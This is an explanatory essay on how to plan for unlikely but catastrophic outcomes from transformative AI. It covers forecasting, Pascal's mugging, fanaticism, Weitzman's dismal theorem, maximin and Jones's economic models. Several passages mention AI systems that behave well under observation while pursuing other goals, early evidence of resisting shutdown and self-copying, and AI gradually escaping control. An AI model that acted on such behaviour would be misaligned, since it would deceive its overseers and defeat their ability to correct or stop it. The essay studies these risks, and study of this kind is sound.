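# Planning for Unlikely, High-Impact Outcomes from Transformative AI

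## What it means to plan for an outcome judged unlikely

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society or the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did, or more. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about whether it will arrive soon and whether people would stay in control of it. Some of those who think a catastrophe is unlikely still want to prepare for one, because the losses would be enormous and in some cases permanent. Defence ministries similarly write plans for wars they do not expect to fight. This approach is harder to apply to AI, because nobody has experienced such a catastrophe and experts disagree widely about how likely it is.

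### The main terms

In 2016, Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave the usual definition of transformative AI, which compares its effects to those of the agricultural and industrial revolutions. The definition doesn't specify what sort of machine would produce those effects. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI scenarios, gives examples that don't require a very advanced general system: narrow AI that ends energy scarcity, a dictatorship that uses AI to make itself almost impossible to overthrow, and an attacker who uses AI to develop a virus that kills nearly everyone.

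Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by its capability, as AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the American policy research organisation RAND, uses roughly this definition and sets out several rivals. The choice of definition matters a good deal. Machines that outperform people at every task and the full automation of labour sound nearly the same, but in one large survey of AI researchers the median dates for the two were 69 years apart.

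Some of that distance comes from the time between building a capability and feeling its effects. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it spreads into products and when it measurably changes productivity, jobs or security. American factories took two to four decades to turn electricity into sector-wide productivity gains, but ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. So a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 may both be right.

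A forecast states how probable an outcome is, or when it will happen. A scenario is a course of events that planners use to test their plans, with or without a probability attached. Readers often mistake scenarios for forecasts and then judge them wrong. The United Nations' climate panel, the IPCC (2007), explained that any one scenario has an infinitesimal probability because the possible futures are endless, but that people can still judge it more or less likely than another if it stands for a cluster of similar futures. It is therefore easy to show that a detailed story about AI in 2027 will not happen as written, but doing so does little to show that the plans tested against it are unnecessary.

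A tail outcome is one to which the planner assigns a low probability and very large consequences. Deep uncertainty is harder to plan for. *Managing deep uncertainty* (Kwakkel, 2017) uses the term for situations where decision-makers do not know, or disagree about, how the system works, how probable its possible futures are, and how important the results are. The two ideas are in tension because a tail outcome presupposes a probability, while a group facing deep uncertainty has no shared one. Both apply to AI, since many individuals have a probability in mind but their estimates differ.

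### Why waiting for proof may mean waiting too long

Insurers can use records of past fires to price fire cover, but there are no past arrivals of AGI to count. Sarma and colleagues point out that the field also has no resolved forecasts, so nobody's track record can be checked. Skill at answering short, precise questions about AI may not carry over to long, vague ones. They cite an analysis of 95 older predictions about AI, which found that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from predictions that had already failed.

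Feedback on AI forecasts is slow and hard to interpret, partly because forecasts can affect what they predict. A confident forecast draws money and talent into AI, which may bring the predicted date closer, while an alarming one may prompt rules that push it back. If a predicted disaster never happens, observers will struggle to tell whether the forecast was wrong from the start or the warning helped prevent it.

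Planning also depends on whether the damage can be undone. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with contributions from over 100 experts, defines loss of control as a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its framework for emergency response on the distinction between those two cases. If recovery is extremely costly but possible, people can respond and learn something for the next time, but if it is impossible, they will have no later case in which to use what they learned.

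Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects waiting for conclusive evidence where the harm would be severe, but concedes that early work may turn out to be infeasible, disproportionate or unnecessary. It therefore defers work on risks that look implausible given foreseeable improvements in AI. The paper argues that capabilities rarely increase sharply without a sharp increase in inputs, so researchers would notice these risks approaching if safety work keeps pace.

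Whether it is safe to wait until the risk is clear depends on how AI develops. According to the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), if progress is extremely rapid and systems commonly behave well under observation while pursuing other goals, waiting might not leave enough time for the technical work and institutions needed to deal with the risk. In the same passage, the report also advises policymakers to consider the costs of preparing for something that may never happen.

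*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives another reason to distrust demands for proof. Calls for "evidence-based" policy helped to delay action on tobacco in the 1960s and on fossil fuels in the 1980s, which benefited those industries. The paper proposes regulation whose first aim is to produce evidence. This seems right, but it helps most with risks that produce some evidence before they cause serious harm.

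### Three questions that people run together

People arguing about AI often confuse three questions: how probable an outcome is, how much weight a probability of that size deserves, and what a given action would change. Someone who says "The chance is one in a hundred, so preparing is a waste" has answered only the first question before deciding how to act. Someone who says "Extinction is at stake, so development must stop" reaches a decision from the severity of the outcome alone.

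The weight a planner gives an unlikely outcome depends on the size of the loss, the other uses of the money, and the planner's tolerance for risk, none of which a forecast contains. Sarma and colleagues note that a government official and a venture capitalist can accept the same forecast and reasonably decide differently. They also warn that an appeal to catastrophe can justify almost any precautionary spending if it is pushed far enough.

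They also observe that a decision-maker who knows an event has a 20 percent chance of happening still knows little about whether a particular course of action would change that chance. Suppose a government puts the chance of one disaster at 2 percent and has a cheap measure that would halve it. It puts the chance of another, equally bad disaster at 40 percent but has no way to change it. The government should fund the cheap measure first, and for the likelier disaster it should fund research into what might work.

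In an interview published by RAND, Jim Mitre, who directs its work on global and emerging risks, declined to guess how AI would develop over five years but argued for preparing for AGI because it is plausible and would matter so much. This argument supports preparing without an estimate of probability, but it doesn't settle which action to take. A crash programme like the Manhattan Project might secure an American lead, but it might also spur China to race. A moratorium would guard against an AI that escapes control, but it might let another country get ahead. At a minimum, Mitre thinks leaders should know what the technology can do and let the people who would use it experiment with it.

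### Unlikely for whom, and which outcome

The same person will often assign very different probabilities to rapid economic change, loss of control and human extinction. These outcomes are also less closely linked than they seem. AI could transform the economy while remaining under human control. Loss of control would not necessarily end in extinction, and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* describes futures that range from the dystopian to the complete marginalisation of humanity. Someone could also cause extinction, or something near it, by using AI to make a weapon, without any AI system getting out of control.

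Even loss of control could happen in different ways. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes cases where people deliberately release highly autonomous systems, and others where AI gradually gains economic, cultural and governmental influence. Someone who finds a machine revolt absurd may find the gradual version easy to believe. People asked whether "AI catastrophe" is unlikely, with no further detail, may therefore be judging different scenarios.

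What the planner expects by default matters as much. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, is a leading advocate of treating AI as a "normal technology" whose effects spread at a human pace. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he holds that this framework is correct unless a discontinuity arrives, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems in a loop. Even then, he thinks no milestone inside a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. The safety researcher Paul Christiano comes close to expecting what Narayanan treats as the exception. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Christiano's view that a hypothetical risk has become "a pretty severe risk even over the next 6-12 months".

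A planner who shares that view must guard against the opposite blind spot. Mowshowitz also thinks superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best human minds in virtually every field, could come in 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz rejects any plan that assumes more time than that, as well as any plan that would collapse if events took longer. The period considered also matters, because an outcome that is improbable before the next election can be probable within the life of a pension.

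### Where AI stands in December 2026

More people now plan for these outcomes partly because of what AI has already done. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the economics writer Noah Smith quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recalling that models in 2023 could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2026 a model solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, in 88 hours. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports the warnings that followed.

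AI also speeds up AI research. Smith quotes the evaluation organisation METR, which studied Anthropic's internal data and guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration in the company's progress. Assessments can therefore go out of date quickly. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues described agents that could reliably finish some half-hour coding tasks but lacked the capacity for sustained autonomous work. By August, the Singapore document reported research on agents with high levels of autonomy in cyber operations. It still distinguished early evidence about component abilities, such as resisting shutdown or self-copying, from evidence that current systems could cause a full loss of control.

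Dwarkesh Patel now predicts that by 2030 AI will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field. The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap* discusses what that forecast means for national security. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, has warned that people could lose control of self-improving systems, and members of Congress have called for a pause.

The doubters also have good arguments. Smith summarises Ramez Naam's case that AI research has diminishing returns and that faster progress will require exponentially more computing power and money. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has sped up, but find that each further unit of progress costs more. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative but argue that human and organisational change will limit how fast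 it remakes society. So people who agree about the technology can still disagree about whether sudden upheaval is unlikely.

### Why belief and conduct can differ

Economists use the term revealed belief for a belief that an observer infers from what a person does, pays or saves. For example, if someone warns that AI might end civilisation and then carries on as before, an observer might naturally infer that the warning was insincere. Such inferences are useful, but they can be wrong because the same behaviour can have several innocent explanations.

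The person may lack the power to change the outcome. A legislator has only one vote, and a company that slows down alone may lose its competitive position without much changing the overall risk. Bengio and colleagues describe the pressure on firms to spend less on safeguards that are costly or slow to develop.

Sometimes there may be no good option. Christiano favours a slowdown but fears it would be painful, because security at the leading laboratories is too weak and powerful systems held back for safety reasons might be leaked or stolen. Even where a good option exists, incentives can get in the way. Sarma and colleagues suggest that laboratories may hesitate to share figures on how far AI automates their research, for fear of competitors, regulators and bad publicity, although common measurements would help everyone see a dangerous acceleration coming.

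Anthropic's investment decisions are a less obvious example. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a data center" within a few years, yet the company has invested more cautiously than that forecast seems to imply. Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, accepts much of the explanation that overextending can destroy a business that is growing tenfold in a year. The tail outcome that threatens the firm is that such AI, or the revenue from it, arrives a little late. An observer who inferred Amodei's beliefs from the company's spending alone would probably get them wrong.

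None of this excuses every gap, as the tobacco precedent shows. It is fairer to judge people by whether they have taken the easy, useful steps within their power than by whether they have done something heroic, because failing to take easy steps is much harder to excuse.

### What the different kinds of evidence can show

Researchers can use theory to work out which actions follow from given probabilities and values, and to identify decision rules with absurd implications, but they cannot get the probabilities from it. Surveys and forecasts record people's stated beliefs and how widely they differ, though nobody can yet check the answers about AGI against what happens. Experiments can isolate how a question's wording or a vivid story affects judgement, but the participants usually have little at stake.

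Written scenarios help planners find the assumptions on which a plan depends, and crisis games add people who must decide under pressure, but neither method measures how likely the crisis is. The set-up of a game can affect what participants recommend. In exercises from 2024 that Sarma and colleagues describe, recommendations varied dramatically with the definition of AGI and with how much warning participants believed they had.

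Official records show what a government has listed, funded or rehearsed, which may be less than its officials privately fear or more than they could carry out. A company's actions are harder to fake than its statements because acting takes resources, but those actions reflect competition and fear of bankruptcy as well as what the company believes. Savings and market prices reflect expectations about growth and disaster that people have backed with money. They are least informative about extinction, because an investor who bet on it correctly would not survive to profit.

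## How decision theory and economics weigh small chances of very large losses

Most formal work on risky choices starts from expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a government can spend $50 billion on a policy that cuts the chance of a $100 trillion loss, roughly a year of the world's output, from 1.0 percent to 0.9 percent. The expected loss falls from $1 trillion to $900 billion, so the policy saves $100 billion in expectation and is worth adopting. If the same money only cuts the chance from 0.10 percent to 0.09 percent, the expected saving is $10 billion, which is less than the policy costs.

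Only the size of the reduction in risk matters in this calculation. Cutting the risk from 50.0 percent to 49.9 percent would also be worth exactly $100 billion, and the policy would still break even at a reduction of 0.05 percentage points. The starting probability only limits how much risk a policy can remove. Eliminating a 0.04 percent chance of losing $100 trillion would be worth $40 billion, which could never justify spending $50 billion.

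The same arithmetic applies when a policy might not work. If a safety programme has a one in ten chance of halving a 1 percent risk, the expected reduction is again 0.05 percentage points and the programme breaks even, so someone who is 90 percent sure it will fail may still have good reason to fund it.

Judging gambles by their expected payoff in dollars has a flaw, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* traces to a puzzle Nicolaus Bernoulli posed in 1713. In the modern version, a player flips a coin until it lands heads and wins $2 if that takes one flip, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three, and so on. Each possibility adds one dollar to the expected value (½ × 2, ¼ × 4, ⅛ × 8), so the total is infinite, yet three players in four win $4 or less. Gabriel Cramér in 1728 and Daniel Bernoulli in 1738 answered that extra money matters less to people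 the richer they are. If the value of money grows with the square root of the amount, Cramér's version of the game is worth about 2.9 coins.

Economists call this adjusted measure of worth utility. It reduces the importance of huge prizes and increases the importance of huge losses. If utility is the logarithm of income, losing half of one's income lowers utility by 0.69 units, and losing 99 percent lowers it by 4.6. The larger loss is less than twice as much money but does nearly seven times as much harm. So even an economist who is skeptical of gambling on huge prizes has reason to give a catastrophe more weight than its cost in dollars suggests.

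### Where tiny probabilities take over

Expected value becomes hard to accept when the stakes can grow without limit. In *Pascal's mugging*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) describes a mugger who has forgotten his gun, but asks Pascal for his wallet anyway and offers to repay him by magic. Pascal puts the chance that the man has such powers and will keep his word at one in 10 quadrillion. The 10 livres in the wallet are worth one happy day to him, so a promise of 10 quadrillion extra happy days would make the trade exactly fair. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion. Pascal now expects to gain 100 days in exchange for one, finds no error in the calculation, and hands over the wallet. Every quantity in the story is finite, so the paradoxes of infinity don't explain the result.

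The most natural objection is that Pascal should trust the mugger less as the promise grows. Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, points out that Bostrom's Pascal reasons this way early in the conversation, when he rates a promise of 20,000 livres as much less credible than a promise of 100, and that the mugger does not challenge him. The objection works only if credibility falls faster than the promise rises, so a promise a thousand times larger must be more than a thousand times less believable. That seems fair for strangers in alleys, but less obviously so when the large number comes from physics or demography and nobody gains by exaggerating it. Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, continues the story with a friend who advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own estimates of expected utility, and the two then consider how far this would protect him from later muggings.

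Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that the problem extends well beyond expected value. In their story, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth 10 years that works with probability 0.999, then for one worth 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap looks like a good deal because it multiplies the prize by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1 percent. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket is worth 10^50,000 years if it works, but the probability of that is below one in 10²¹, so its owner will almost certainly die that night.

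There are only three ways to respond. On a *reckless* theory, the whole chain of swaps is worth making, so any sure good is worth giving up for an arbitrarily small chance of a sufficiently large one. On a *timid* theory, at least one swap is not worth making, because no increase in the prize, however large, would make up for that tiny drop in probability. The third response is to deny transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. One can then approve every swap and still prefer the original ticket.

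The same choice arises for losses, which matter more here. Someone who is reckless about losses will accept a certain, very large harm to avoid an arbitrarily small chance of a sufficiently larger one. In planning for AI, that attitude could justify almost any sacrifice for almost any reduction in risk. Someone who is timid about losses must hold that, beyond some point, further disaster makes the outcome hardly any worse. Beckstead and Thomas find this especially hard to believe, since each additional year of misery seems no less bad than the one before.

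Timidity also makes choices depend on things they cannot affect. If value has an upper limit, and distant galaxies already hold enough happy lives to bring the universe near it, then rescuing hundreds of millions of people from extreme poverty would add almost no value. A timid planner may still favor long shots. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians cannot quite rule out a conspiracy to hide a horrible past. If the official history is true, the world is already almost as good as it can be, so helping people adds little value. The planner may therefore prefer helping a few people only if the conspiracy is real to helping everyone alive if the official history is true, even though the conspiracy is very unlikely.

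The obvious way to resist the trilemma is to deny that every swap is an improvement. The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson, who thinks recklessness is correct, concedes that a reader may find it easier to reject one swap than to accept the end of the chain. The story therefore shows the unwelcome implications of each position, and readers have to decide which they would rather accept.

### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

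Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, argues that rejecting fanaticism has worse implications than accepting it. He defines fanaticism as the claim that, for any probability above zero and any finite value one could have for certain, there is some larger finite value such that having that probability of getting it is better than having the smaller value for certain. His main example is a donor with $2,000 choosing between two charities. One will certainly save a life by distributing bednets against malaria. The other studies whether an exotic form of matter could run minds in the far future, and has a minute chance of bringing infinitely many blissful lives into existence. The example involves infinite value, but fanaticism as he defines it doesn't require that.

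Anyone who denies that a minute chance of a large enough benefit can beat every sure benefit must accept that some sure benefit, say one life saved, is better than a minute chance of saving lives, however many it might save. Wilkinson asks whether that minute chance could still beat a smaller sure benefit. If it can, then multiplying all the stakes by the same factor will eventually reverse the ranking, although the odds and proportions are unchanged. If it cannot beat any sure benefit, however trivial, then somewhere between the minute probability and certainty there are two almost identical probabilities where an astronomical benefit at the lower one is no better than a trivial benefit at the higher one.

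In Wilkinson's most striking argument, an opponent of fanaticism judges a safe option at least as good as a risky one whatever happened in the ancient Indus Valley, which neither option can affect. This person is also very uncertain how good or bad life there was, with a probability distribution that has broad enough tails. Wilkinson shows that, once this uncertainty is added to both options, the risky one can have a better chance of reaching every level of total value, so even a very weak rule of rationality favours it. The opponent of fanaticism then has to prefer the gamble today, while knowing that years of archaeological digging would remove the uncertainty and, whatever turned up, lead them to judge the risky option no better again.

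These are strong arguments, but Beckstead and Thomas have an equally awkward one on the other side. A reckless person will swap any prize for a half chance of some larger prize, swap that larger prize for a quarter chance of a still larger one, and so on. These chances can be combined into a single lottery that gives a half chance of the first larger prize, a quarter chance of the second, an eighth chance of the third, and so on. The reckless person must prefer this lottery to every prize it could give, so whatever they win, they will want to trade it for a new ticket. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, takes the more common view that pursuing tiny chances that will almost certainly fail is an apparent counterexample to expected value theory, and argues for a moderate theory instead.

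Even if Wilkinson is right, fanaticism has weaker implications for policy than its name suggests. The principle implies that for any long shot, *some* stake is large enough to justify taking it. It doesn't show that any real outcome of AI has a stake that large, or that a particular project has any positive effect on the outcome's probability.

### Monton's case for ignoring very small probabilities

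Bradley Monton, in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), would round sufficiently small probabilities down to zero. He calls this Nicolausian discounting, after Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested the idea in a 1714 letter. The argument is that maximising expected value works well over a long series of similar gambles, because wins and losses average out, but people live only once, and not long enough to expect to win a one-in-a-quadrillion bet. Wilkinson grants that this has some force when people choose for themselves. But he replies that countless people make moral decisions, and if all of them follow expected value, the world as a whole will eventually benefit from the long shots.

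That reply is weaker for a one-off event such as the arrival of an AI that escapes control, because humanity doesn't get a long series of those either. But Monton's rule has a more basic problem. An outcome's probability depends on how finely one describes it. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, describes a game that pays a randomly chosen whole number of dollars between −1 and some very large number. The game is clearly worth playing, but each possible payment is so improbable that the rule would ignore it. The rule would also ignore a risk of AI catastrophe if an analyst split that risk into enough detailed scenarios.

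Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ignoring only the extreme ends of the range of outcomes, except to break ties. Their version handles Pruss's game, but a chance of creating 10⁸⁰ lives that falls just below the threshold still counts for less than a chance of creating one life that falls just above it. Anyone who discounts also needs a procedure for deciding which small probabilities to ignore. Cibinel (2023) argues in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* that any such procedure either brings back fanatical verdicts or produces circular preferences.

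For risk managers, the most practical objection to ignoring outcomes below a probability threshold comes from *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022). People who ignore an improbable state of the world become indifferent to how improbable it is and how bad it would be. They have no reason to prefer a very small risk to one many times larger if both fall below the threshold.

Rethink Priorities' *an epistemic defense of rounding down* distinguishes two easily confused reasons for rounding small probabilities down to zero. One might ignore a small objective chance, like that of a particular lottery ticket winning, or a small degree of belief that reflects uncertainty about how the world is, which evidence may be too coarse to measure. The second reason seems more applicable to AI. If nobody can tell a chance of one in a trillion from one in a quadrillion, it is unwise to base a budget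 on the difference.

### Whether a 1 or 10 percent risk belongs with these puzzles

The probabilities in this literature are far smaller than those in most arguments about AI. In Bostrom's version of Pascal's mugging, Pascal acts on a chance of one in 10 quadrillion, and Monton's own threshold for ignoring a possibility is around one in 2 quadrillion. The eighteenth-century naturalist Comte de Buffon proposed a much higher threshold of one in 10,000, which is still a hundred times smaller than 1 percent. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the lifetime odds of dying in a car crash at about 1 in 100, and few people consider it fanatical to wear a seatbelt. Someone who thinks AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, let alone 10 percent, can't dismiss that risk as a case of Pascal's mugging.

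With about eight billion people alive, reducing the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points saves eight million lives in expectation, not counting anyone born later. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis can handle that. The puzzles return when an advocate multiplies a tiny reduction in risk by trillions of possible future lives and claims the result outweighs everything else.

A better version of the objection concerns how much any one person can change. The chance of catastrophe might be 1 percent while the chance that a particular donation averts it is one in a billion. Balfour (2021), in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, rebuilds the mugging on this basis, replacing magic with plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny effects everyday actions might have on it. The EA Forum's entry *Pascal's mugging* replies that work on such causes is not fundamentally different from voting,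 which people still think is worthwhile even though one ballot hardly ever decides the result.

The comparison with voting is persuasive where many small contributions add up. Suppose 1,000 projects each reduce a risk by one in a million. Together they reduce it by 0.1 percentage points, which is worth $100 billion in the opening example, or an average of $100 million per project. If every funder dismissed its own contribution as too small, none of the projects would be funded. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* similarly suggests that someone who wears a seat belt on a 500-mile drive may be acting on a general commitment to reduce a 1 percent lifetime risk, without calculating the gain from that one trip. The essay also warns that this does not justify just any sacrifice for a one-in-a-million chance of a very large payoff. A summary of Petra Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the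 Far Future* distinguishes the objection that the risk is too small to count from the objection that one's effect on it is too small to count, and reports that Kosonen rejects both.

Some theories that reject fanaticism would still give the same answer as expected value here. Wilkinson cites Christian Tarsney's argument that, given reasonable uncertainty about how much value the rest of the universe contains, any sensible theory will often recommend the long shot, at least when the probabilities are above about one in a billion. A government that cuts a risk from 1.0 to 0.9 percent changes the probability by one in a thousand, which is a million times that threshold.

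None of this establishes that 1 percent is the right probability for AI. Someone who invents a figure because "surely it can't be zero" may be much closer to Pascal's wager than the size of the figure implies. Economists have also found that doubt about the probabilities can matter more than the probabilities themselves.

### The dismal theorem

Martin Weitzman studied such doubt in climate economics. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he presented what he called the dismal theorem, under which the expected loss can be unbounded when people have to infer the odds of disaster from limited evidence.

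Let *C* be future consumption as a fraction of today's. Economists commonly assume that an extra unit of consumption in the future is worth *C*^(−γ) times as much as one today, where γ measures how quickly the value of an extra unit falls as people get richer. If γ is 2, people living on a tenth of today's consumption value an extra unit 100 times as much as people do now. To decide how much to give up today for one more guaranteed unit in the future, a planner needs the average of *C*^(−γ) across all possible futures.

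Let *Y* be the logarithm of *C*, so that the quantity to average is e^(−γ*Y*). If *Y* follows a normal distribution with a known mean μ and variance σ², the average is e^(−γμ + γ²σ²/2). This may be large, but it is finite, so the planner can still use the usual analysis.

In practice the planner has to estimate σ from a limited number of observations. Weitzman showed that if the planner starts with no firm view of σ and averages over the values it might have, the bell curve turns into Student's *t* distribution, which has much fatter tails. On a bell curve, a result more than five standard deviations below the mean has a probability of about 3 in 10 million. On a *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom, a result more than five units of scale below the centre has a probability of nearly 8 in 1,000.

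With fat tails, the probability of worse outcomes shrinks only as a power of *Y*, while the harm grows exponentially. As a simplified example, let γ be 2 and suppose consumption has a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling to a tenth, a 1 in 16,000 chance of falling to a hundredth, and a 1 in 81,000 chance of falling to a thousandth. Multiplying each probability by the value of an extra unit of consumption gives about 0.1, 0.6 and 12. A fall to one ten-thousandth, the next case in the series, adds about 390. Each disaster is less likely than the last but adds more to the total, so the sum grows without limit. Further observations make the tail thinner, but no finite number of them makes the sum finite.

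Weitzman kept the expected loss from climate change finite by assuming a limit on how bad things could get, tied to the value people put on survival. He did not conclude that society should spend everything it has on climate policy, but he showed that the expected loss rises without bound as that limit is relaxed. The recommended policy therefore depends heavily on a limit that economists can't estimate from past data. He thought economists should be much less confident in precise cost-benefit figures where catastrophes are possible.

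William Nordhaus, who built the best-known economic model of climate change, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under special conditions. As consumption approaches zero, the value of an extra unit must rise without limit, and the probability distribution must stay fat-tailed. If either condition fails, the expected loss is finite. Nordhaus also objected that, under such a utility function, society would pay an unlimited price to remove any extinction risk, however small, which is not how people treat other dangers. The theorem leaves out the chance to learn that things are going badly and change course in time.

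Nordhaus has the better argument about infinity, but his solution requires losses to stop getting worse at some point, an attitude Beckstead and Thomas call timid. This is easier to defend if one counts only people now alive, since death is a very large but finite loss to the person who dies. Learning in time to act is more plausible for a climate that warms over decades than for an AI system that behaves well until it can no longer be stopped. Weitzman's warning about false precision applies to both, and AI forecasters have even less of a record from which to estimate σ than climate scientists do.

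### Preparing for the worst case

If probabilities are so unreliable, a planner might try to do without them. Under the maximin rule, which John Rawls made famous in political philosophy, the planner chooses the option whose worst possible result is least bad. The precautionary principle is looser, and the version in the 1992 Rio Declaration says that lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Stronger versions put the burden of proof on whoever wants to introduce a new technology.

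Maximin gives absurd advice when applied strictly. The economist John Harsanyi imagined a New Yorker who can keep a tedious job at home or fly to Chicago for a much better one. The worst result of flying is death in a crash, so under maximin the New Yorker should stay. Maximin also rejects the policy at the start of this section, because after the government spends its $50 billion, the worst case is still a $100 trillion loss and the government is $50 billion poorer. For the same reason, it rejects every measure that costs money and only makes a catastrophe less likely, and can recommend only measures that remove the worst case or make it less severe.

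Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who once ran the White House office that reviews regulations, defends a much narrower use of the rule in *Maximin* (2020) and *Averting Catastrophe* (2021). He thinks regulators should normally estimate probabilities and compare costs with benefits, but that eliminating the worst case makes sense when they cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes, the worst case is catastrophic, and the cost of removing it is not extreme. These conditions are sensible, but the last two are matters of degree, so a regulator who can't say whether a catastrophe has a chance of one in ten or one in a billion still has to decide how much is too much to spend on preventing it.

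Sunstein also made the best-known objection to precaution. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he argued that the strong precautionary principle is paralysing, because every option carries risks and the principle therefore forbids every option. A country that gives up nuclear power to avoid accidents may burn more coal, and a regulator who delays a risky drug may leave patients to die of the disease. He argued that people find the principle helpful only because they notice some of the risks and overlook the rest.

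This objection applies especially to AI. A moratorium carries the danger, raised by Jim Mitre, of falling behind another country. It would also delay any medicines that advanced AI might discover, and about 60 million people die each year. If developing AI and pausing it both have a catastrophic worst case, maximin gives no clear answer. Smaller measures, such as storing model weights securely or having a tested way to shut a system down, mostly avoid the objection because they create few new dangers.

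### Jones's model of when to stop

The economist Charles Jones puts the benefits and the danger of AI in the same equation. In *The AI Dilemma* (2023), Jones considers a society that can use advanced AI for as many years as it likes. While it does so, consumption grows at a rate *g*, but each year there is a constant risk δ that AI kills everyone. After *T* years the probability of survival is e^(−δ*T*), and consumption has grown from *c*₀ to *c*₀e^(*gT*). The society therefore chooses *T* to maximise

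e^(−δ*T*) × *u*(*c*₀e^(*gT*)),

where *u* is the utility of being alive with a given level of consumption, and death counts as zero.

One more year of AI raises consumption by a fraction *g*, which is worth *g* × *c* × *u*′(*c*), where *u*′(*c*) is the utility of an extra unit. It also puts the whole of *u*(*c*) at risk with probability δ. The society should stop when the two are equal, which happens when

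*u*(*c*) / (*c* × *u*′(*c*)) = *g*/δ.

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones takes it to be about 6 in the United States today. With growth of 10 percent a year and a risk of 1 percent a year, the right side is 10. Life is not yet valuable enough to justify stopping, so the society uses AI until it is rich enough for the value of life to reach 10.

How long that takes depends on γ, the same measure of how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

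| γ | Years of AI use | Consumption when it stops | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic utility) | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times today's | 2% |

In the logarithmic case, a society with fairly ordinary preferences accepts an alarming one-in-three chance of extinction in return for becoming enormously rich. With a γ of 2 or 3, people soon have most of what consumption can give them, and the main thing left to protect is their lives. Doubling the annual risk to 2 percent lowers the right side to 5, below the current value of life, and the society should not start in any of the three cases.

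The model also shows how the argument about recklessness affects a practical calculation. Suppose AI made consumption infinite overnight but carried a one-time risk of extinction. Logarithmic utility has no upper limit, so a society with that utility function would accept any risk short of certain death. If γ is 2 and today's utility is set at 6, infinite consumption raises utility only to 7, and the same algebra gives a maximum acceptable risk of one in seven. An economist who chooses a utility function for convenience is therefore also choosing between timidity and recklessness, perhaps without noticing.

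Longer lives change the result more than higher consumption does, at least when γ is above 1. Suppose people discount the future by 1 percent a year and have a 1 percent annual chance of dying, and that AI would halve that chance. Their combined discount rate would fall from 2 percent to 1.5 percent, making their expected future a third more valuable. They would accept a one-off extinction risk of up to 25 percent in exchange. Jones's fuller calculations give cut-offs of roughly this size even for people with a γ of 2 or 3. The intuition is that people are now risking years of life to gain more years of life, so being rich no longer makes them more cautious.

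These results assume that one decision-maker controls AI, knows δ, and can stop whenever it likes, none of which is true at present. The society in the model also can't make AI safer by spending money or waiting, and it cares far more about people alive now than about the generations that extinction would prevent. Giving those generations more weight would lower the acceptable risk, drastically in some versions of the model. The model is most useful for identifying which disagreements matter. For example, two people who both assume a 1 percent annual risk can differ by 35 years on when to stop, solely because one uses a γ of 1 and the other a γ of 2.

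### Jones's model of how much to spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones models a society that can spend money to reduce the risk. The paper starts with the Covid-19 pandemic as a comparison, when the United States in effect gave up about 4 percent of its output to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. American regulators commonly value a statistical life at about $10 million, based largely on the extra pay workers demand for slightly more dangerous jobs. At that rate, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of American output per head.

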